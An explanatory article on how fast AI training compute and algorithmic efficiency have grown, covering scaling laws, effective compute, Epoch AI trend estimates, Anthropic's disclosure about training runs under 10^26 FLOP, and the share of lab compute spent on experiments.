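# How fast compute and algorithmic efficiency grow in AI, and whether the pace can last

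## The two growth rates and how they combine

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved through two trends whose effects multiply. Developers train their systems with more computing power each year, and researchers find better algorithms and data, so that each unit of computing power achieves more. Forecasters often estimate that each trend contributes a three- to fourfold gain per year. Both rates affect how soon AI systems might do the work of AI researchers and how fast a company with fewer chips can catch up with a leader.

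### Compute and the stages of training

Computing work is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives public estimates for three of OpenAI's language models in his 2024 essay *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023.

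A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Post-training follows and is largely reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things, during post-training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

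Laboratories also do many research runs and tests besides the final training of released models, and the computing these use is called experiment compute. They need it because small trials can mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Conversely, reasoning training would probably have done little for a model the size of GPT-2.

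### Scaling laws

Pretraining loss is the usual measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text. At each token, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Some researchers prefer perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which in this case is 8. Both numbers depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and on which text the test uses, so they are hard to compare between model families, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

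A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to relate loss to the size of a run. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable, so more compute cannot remove it. A/Nᵃ is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the added loss from training on a finite amount of data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists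 the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so its training compute is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with the public estimate.

With C fixed, a bigger model has to be trained on less data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of a tenfold increase in compute into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280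 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. The fitted formula accounts for the result. Gopher's size penalty is about 0.05 and its data penalty about 0.25, while Chinchilla's are about 0.08 and 0.16. The gap above E therefore shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25 with the same compute.

The relevant quantity for growth rates is the best loss a developer can reach with a given C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it by substituting D = C/6N into the formula and then choosing the N that minimizes L. One further step shows that the gap between L and E shrinks in proportion to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b), and this power is about −0.15 with the fitted values of a and b. A tenfold increase in compute therefore closes about 30% of the gap, and the next tenfold increase closes about 30% of the remainder. Because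 equal multiples of compute shrink the gap by equal proportions, people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

The formula is better for showing the general shape of the curve than for predicting the loss of a particular large run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows between the small runs used to fit it and the large runs it is used to predict. Developers also don't always want the lowest loss for their training budget. Many train a smaller model on far more data than the optimum because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

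### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a fixed recipe of algorithms and data gives a rising curve. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left. Algorithmic progress is the speed of this leftward shift, measured as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability.

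If reaching some capability took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10²⁴ this year, the efficiency gain is a factor of 3. A developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or use the full 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new methods and get a model that would have required 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old ones. That larger figure is the model's effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. The gain is always measured relative to a base year, whose methods are assigned an efficiency of 1.

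The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because the definition also covers gains from better data, which may well be the larger part. In small pretraining experiments, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) attributed a 12.0-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to data and a 3.7-fold gain to changes in the models.

A single efficiency factor makes sense only if the whole curve moves left by the same distance, but some methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with mixture of experts, an existing design in which only part of the model works on each token. Using made-up numbers, Davidson supposes that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵.

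Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can greatly cut the compute needed to match the larger model, but it does not by itself let anyone surpass that model with the same compute budget. Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability, can therefore be much faster than progress at the frontier. Multiplying a catch-up rate by the growth of the largest training runs would then overstate effective compute.

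### Converting and combining the rates

Sources give growth in three interchangeable ways: as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it gains log₁₀ g OOMs a year and doubles every 12 × (log 2 / log g) months. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency is also the time it takes the compute needed for a fixed capability to halve.

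| Factor per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months | 16 times |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81 times |
| 3.16 | 0.50 | 7.2 months | 100 times |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 months | 256 times |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 625 times |
| 12 | 1.08 | 3.3 months | 20,736 times |

Growth factors multiply, so OOMs add. If a company's training compute grows 4-fold a year and its algorithms and data become 3 times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold in one year, 144-fold in two, 1,728-fold in three and 20,736-fold in four. In OOMs, that is 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 a year, or about 4.3 over four years. Physical compute accounts for 56% of the growth on this logarithmic scale, and efficiency for 44%. Over four years, compute growth alone would multiply effective compute by 256, and efficiency gains alone would multiply it by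 81.

Small disagreements about the yearly rates compound into large ones. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, their combined growth over four years is about 6,600 times, compared with about 65,500 times if each grows fourfold. An estimate of "three to four times a year" for both rates therefore covers a tenfold range of outcomes over that period.

### Where the pairing comes from

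Aschenbrenner's essay did much to popularise the idea that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. The compute figure is based on Epoch AI's records of training runs, which show the compute behind frontier systems growing at roughly that rate for 15 years. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would have given only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. Most of the rise came from higher spending and from chips designed specifically for AI.

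The growth rate for algorithmic efficiency has weaker support than the one for compute. Aschenbrenner started with image recognition, where research was mostly public and the data went back a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu had found gains of about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021 on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. Epoch AI then estimated a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023, with wider error bars. As a rough check, Situational Awareness compares prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had at its own, and from this the paper infers, by what it calls a naive calculation, that perhaps half of the growth in effective compute between them came from algorithms. By then the leading laboratories had stopped publishing the data needed to settle the question.

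The two rates are also unequal over the period that Aschenbrenner examines most closely. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, physical compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, while algorithms added an estimated 1 to 2 OOMs. For the four years after GPT-4, his best guess is that effective compute will grow by about 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000. If compute and efficiency each grew by half an OOM a year, the total would be only 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner expects about 2 OOMs from efficiency, so his best guess requires about 3 from compute. He considers 3 plausible and 2 "very likely".

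The definitions allow the two rates to differ. Compute growth depends on how much companies spend on chips and how good the chips are, while growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on research. The rates are still partly linked, because researchers need compute for experiments to find and test better methods, and scale-dependent methods help only when training runs grow.

### Which compute, which efficiency, and for how long

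The compute used in the largest training runs, the total computing power of AI chips on sale and one laboratory's experiment compute can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the largest runs would have to use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer and longer. Effective compute, as defined here, uses the training figure. Experiment compute affects the other factor, algorithmic efficiency, because it limits how fast researchers can find efficiency gains.

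Efficiency is harder to measure because the result depends on what counts as the same capability. A measure based on pretraining loss leaves out gains from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect across open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Among models with equal base-model loss, the score rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

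Aschenbrenner's half an OOM leaves out most gains from post-training. He counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and tool use separately, as "unhobbling". He judges these gains to be roughly as large as those from compute and algorithmic efficiency, though hard to put on the same scale. Someone who includes post-training will therefore get a higher rate than he did, without necessarily disagreeing about the facts. Differing definitions, along with sparse data, help explain why the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

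The length of time matters as much as the rates do. Ten years at 4 times a year would multiply training compute by about a million, and ten years at 3 times a year would multiply efficiency by about 59,000. A trend that holds until 2028 may not be able to hold until 2036, and compute and efficiency need not slow down together. Neither has to slow down in the near term. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Saying that the pace will last means forecasting that the FLOP in the largest training runs will keep growing about fourfold a year, and that the FLOP needed for a fixed capability, with post-training included, will keep falling about threefold a year. Each forecast needs its own end date.

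## How fast training compute has grown, by year and by AI domain

Training compute is better documented than algorithmic efficiency, with records that begin decades before language models. But most figures are estimates, because leading laboratories usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons.

### Estimating a single run

The main database, which Epoch AI maintains, covers more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes the figures and describes how Epoch's staff arrive at them. If a developer reports its training compute, they enter that number. Otherwise they prefer to count operations, which for a language model means multiplying parameters by training tokens by six. If the developer has not disclosed parameters or data, they work from the hardware:

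training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer discloses that it ran 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 45 days is 3.9 million seconds, so the chips could have done at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation the estimate is 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 30% it is 3.5 × 10²⁵. Outsiders often have to guess the utilisation, so counting operations is the preferred method.

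When Epoch's staff have less information than this, they estimate a model's training compute from its training cost or by comparing its benchmark scores with those of other models. An estimate from benchmark scores relies on the assumption that more capable models used more compute, so it is not evidence that they did.

Our World in Data gives its "confident" estimates a 90% interval from a third of the stated figure to three times it. For "likely" estimates the factor is 10, and for "speculative" ones it is 31. A threefold error in the compute estimate for the last model of a ten-year series changes the yearly growth factor by about 12%, but in a two-year series it changes the factor by 73%. Claims about how fast compute grew in the past year or two are therefore much less reliable than claims about the past decade.

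### From single runs to a frontier trend

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis defined a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Using the top ten models instead of only the largest limits the influence of any one unusual model, and the slope changed little when the researchers tried every cutoff from the top 1 to the top 20. They also tested whether a line with a bend or a jump fitted well enough to justify the extra complexity.

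The first widely cited estimate was much higher than today's. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of about 11.5x a year. In their data, compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, covers a longer period. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after deep learning arrived. It also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries but whose compute grew more slowly.

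| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs | From 2012 | 11.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable models | 2010–2022 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) |
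| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 |

Much of the gap between OpenAI's figure and the later ones arises because they cover different periods. Epoch AI lists AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and GNMT, a Google translation model released four years later, at 6.6 × 10²¹. That 14,000-fold increase works out to about 11 times a year, close to OpenAI's rate. From GNMT to GPT-3, a little under four years, compute grew only 47-fold, or less than three times a year. In 2024 Epoch AI tentatively suggested that researchers could scale up early deep-learning experiments quickly because these were small compared with the hardware already available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, it suggested, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

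The growth rate after 2018 also depends on whether analysts count two Go systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The 2024 analysis left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers the rate from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too little to distort any trend.

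Epoch AI's estimate of 4 to 5 times a year is consistent with the growth from GPT-3 to later large models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4 times a year would put the largest model at 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and 5 times a year would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released nine months later, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵. Compute for the largest models at individual companies grew at similar rates, about 5 times a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 times at Meta, though these figures have wide uncertainty intervals.

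Epoch AI's November 2026 update still puts compute growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and says that compute among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold. A 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years at that rate. If the rise were spread over the nearly seven years from January 2020 to November 2026, growth would be only 3.9 times a year. The two figures are most consistent if most of the rise had happened by late 2025 or early 2026, so they are weak evidence about the past year's training runs.

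### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Developers have raised training compute by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying faster ones. The number of chips contributed most, accounting on a logarithmic scale for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models and 48% among the five largest, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, which leaves roughly 20% to 27% for faster chips. With total growth of 4.2 times a year, these shares mean that each year developers use 1.8 to 2 times as many chips, run them about 1.6 times as long, and use chips that are 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

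The split between training time and chip speed is approximate. When Epoch AI measured the length of runs directly, it found growth of 1.4 times a year since 2020, which accounts for only about a fifth of a fivefold yearly increase on a logarithmic scale. Utilisation contributed little, growing about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with usable data, and Epoch AI left it out of the main breakdown.

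Google trained NASv3 on 800 GPUs in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Between these two runs, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.5 per year, which is far too slow to explain the growth in training compute without longer runs and faster chips.

Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that since 2023 the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together these multiply to 5.2, close to the observed growth rate, though the periods do not match exactly. Rising spending therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That share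 includes both more chips and longer runs, because developers pay for both.

### Differences between domains

The record for training compute has passed from one branch of AI to another. In Epoch AI's list, GNMT held the record in 2016, an image classifier took it in 2018, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took it in October 2019. GPT-3 overtook AlphaStar seven months later. The record can therefore rise smoothly even when growth within each domain is very uneven.

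The table below compares the largest model in each domain at the end of 2013 with the largest by June 2022. If a domain has no model listed by the end of 2013, the comparison starts with its first listed model. Each growth rate is calculated from only those two models, so it is much rougher than a fitted trend.

| Domain | Starting model (FLOP) | Largest by June 2022 (FLOP) | Growth per year between them |
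|---|---|---|---|
| Language | DistBelief NNLM, 2013 (2.6 × 10¹⁸) | PaLM, 2022 (2.5 × 10²⁴) | 4.5 |
| Vision | Unsupervised feature learner, 2012 (6.0 × 10¹⁷) | CoCa, 2022 (7.3 × 10²²) | 3.3 |
| Image generation | GANs, 2014 (5.2 × 10¹⁷) | Parti, 2022 (5.1 × 10²³) | 5.6 |
| Games | DQN, 2013 (2.8 × 10¹⁵) | AlphaStar, 2019 (1.1 × 10²³) | 20 |
| Biology | SPIDER2, 2016 (1.8 × 10¹⁶) | ProtBERT-BFD, 2021 (3.9 × 10²²) | 25 |
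| Robotics | DD-PPO, 2019 (7.8 × 10²⁰) | Gato, 2022 (4.0 × 10²¹) | 2 |

Training compute has grown fastest in domains that started with tiny models and then adopted hardware and methods other researchers had already developed. If the games series starts with AlphaGo Fan in 2015, which used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, its growth rate falls from 20 to 4 times a year. Compute for language models also grew faster while they were catching up. Epoch AI found that it grew 9.5 times a year overall from June 2017 to May 2024, but that growth for the ten largest models slowed to about 5 times a year after they caught up with the rest of the field around 2020.

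Growth can also stop within a domain. DeepMind's later game systems, GOAT and Student of Games, used 2.4 × 10²² and 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in 2021, less than AlphaStar had used two years before. The robotics row includes only two models, one of which, Gato, also played games and handled language, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Video is even harder to separate from other domains. Microsoft's NÜWA, which generated both images and video, used 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2021, about a seventieth of what Google used to train Parti the following year.

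By June 2022 the largest language model had used about 5 times as much training compute as the largest image generator, 34 times as much as the largest pure vision model and 64 times as much as the largest biology model. Many well-known results outside language needed far less compute than the largest training runs. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, used 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, used 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than AlexNet.

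### When the best model is not the largest

Among language models, too, the most capable system has not always been the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, and still outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

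Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From about September 2024, new reasoning methods let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving varies by benchmark. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the performance that had previously required $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

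OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time than the company had, with Anthropic's models already ahead at coding. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, including research runs, than to develop GPT-4.5.

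GPT-5 was an unusually visible example of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6 times a year, while growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56. Some developers did train much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat their best rivals. In a note that Willison reproduces, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

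In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It based this on an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further tripling would greatly increase the total.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶ disclosure

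Anthropic's figures from December 2026 suggest that the gap lasted longer, at least at one company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training. Some had used considerably less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models.

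The disclosure puts these models far below the trend for the largest runs. Growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 would give 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and 5 times a year would give 1.1 × 10²⁸. A run under 10²⁶ FLOP is at least 26 times smaller than the first figure and 110 times smaller than the second. Such a run is also less than five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. For a model released in 2026, that means growth of at most 1.5 to 1.8 times a year since GPT-4, similar to the rate for the state-of-the-art models of 2025.

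McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models, but the exceptions could be the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and cost of frontier models from public information, made this point in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov reads the wording as consistent with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Mythos and Fable, the models at the top of Anthropic's range, and probably for Opus 5.5. Some earlier Opus models would then fall below that threshold. Nesov had previously guessed that pretraining the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and now uses a figure about four times lower. Errors of that size are normal in outside estimates of undisclosed models.

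Even on Nesov's reading, Anthropic's largest models would fall short of fivefold yearly growth. One case in the reply supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5 times a year from GPT-3 would have reached about 17 times that, or 5 × 10²⁷, by the time Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Nesov guesses that the next large pretraining run, which Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take 1.5 × 10²⁷. That would be 75 times GPT-4's compute after almost four years, or growth of about 3 times a year. If Nesov's guesses are right, single runs at Anthropic could still be growing quickly even though most of its released models are small.

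IT之家 reports that McCandlish said Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, rival frontier models may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, even though Claude took less.

In a post published the same day, Kaplan went further than McCandlish and wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research and development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

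Distillation makes it harder to say how much compute a capability requires, because the smaller model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI asks whether the total should include that compute. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos 5. If so, a competitor without a model like Mythos could not reproduce Opus 4.8 with only the compute used in its final training run.

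The claim that frontier capability requires 5 times more compute each year is therefore wrong if it refers to the final run of the best model. Since GPT-4, several state-of-the-art models have used amounts of training compute that imply growth of less than 2 times a year. The fivefold rate still describes the largest language-model runs from 2020 to about 2025 well, and single runs may return to it. Spending on compute has kept growing at about the old pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the increase at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

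## How much computing goes into experiments

Anthropic and OpenAI spend their growing compute budgets on more than training new models. A laboratory uses some of its chips to answer users' requests and others for the final training runs of the models it releases. Much of the rest goes into experiments: tests of new methods at various sizes, trial runs that prepare for a final run ("derisking runs"), and models that the company never releases. Laboratories also use compute to generate synthetic training data, which published figures rarely separate from experiments.

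### How laboratories divide their computing

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. It started with figures OpenAI had shown investors, which journalists later reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

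It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale gives about $400 million. All of OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of its spending on R&D compute. The other $4.5 billion, about two-thirds of everything OpenAI spent on compute that year, went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

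The 10% figure doesn't depend much on the accounting assumption. If OpenAI was spreading its research cost over four years instead of two, R&D compute was $7 billion and the share was about 7%. The share depends much more on which models a company trains in a given year. GPT-4o probably took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $30 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Without a run as large as GPT-4.5, the final runs would have been a far smaller part of the total.

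Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released about a quarter later, since developers pay for training some months before a release.

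| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of models, Hailuo. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its filing counts only the fees it paid to outside compute providers and leaves out any hardware it owns.

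Denain and Wu had reason to expect higher shares at the Chinese companies, because a developer behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models, and skip much of the experimentation. It could then match a leader's results for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

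All these percentages are shares of spending, and the split in FLOP is probably less lopsided. Experiments leave chips idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them or wait between runs. If final runs reached 30% utilisation and other research 15%, final runs that took 10% of the spending would perform about 18% of the FLOP.

Laboratories have also begun to spend heavily on running AI agents for their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September study of work inside the company, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. A breakdown for 2026 would have to count this use separately from experiments and from serving customers.

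### How fast experiment compute grows

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each dollar also bought 1.49 times as much computing, in line with the recent trend for AI chips, R&D compute grew about 2.7-fold. These totals include final training runs. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on experiments in 2024, so even if the entire $9 billion had gone to experiments in 2025, experiment compute would have grown only about threefold, assuming the same gain in computing per dollar. Growth of 2.7 to 3 times a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for one company over one year, though it depends on a projection and on a hardware trend that may not match what OpenAI paid.

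Growth in R&D compute is harder to estimate for 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion, of which a little over half went to R&D, compared with nearly three-quarters in 2024. If that share held steady in 2026, R&D compute grew about 4.5-fold after allowing for better chips. If the share fell to 40% because OpenAI was serving more users, R&D compute grew about 3.3-fold.

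The range is wider still for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew much faster, from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion, so serving customers probably took a rising share of the chips. If serving them cost 20 cents per dollar of revenue in both periods, the rest of the expense grew 2.7-fold. At 40 cents, it grew only 1.3-fold. Outsiders don't know the actual serving cost, so they can't tell how fast Anthropic's research budget grew.

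One reason to expect laboratories to keep increasing the compute they use for experiments is that AI tools help researchers produce ideas and code faster, which leaves more ideas waiting to be tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this gives a company a strong incentive to buy R&D compute in proportion.

### Why some experiments have to be large

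Researchers try most ideas on small models first because small runs cost less. But the benefit of a method can change with the size of the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and that this factor drops by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in size. At 10²¹ FLOP the factor is 1.2, so the method still saves compute. At 10²³ it saves nothing. At 10²⁵ the factor is 0.8, and the developer needs 25% more compute than with the old method. A laboratory that stopped testing at 10²¹ FLOP would adopt the method and waste $80 million of a $400 million final run at 10²⁵ FLOP.

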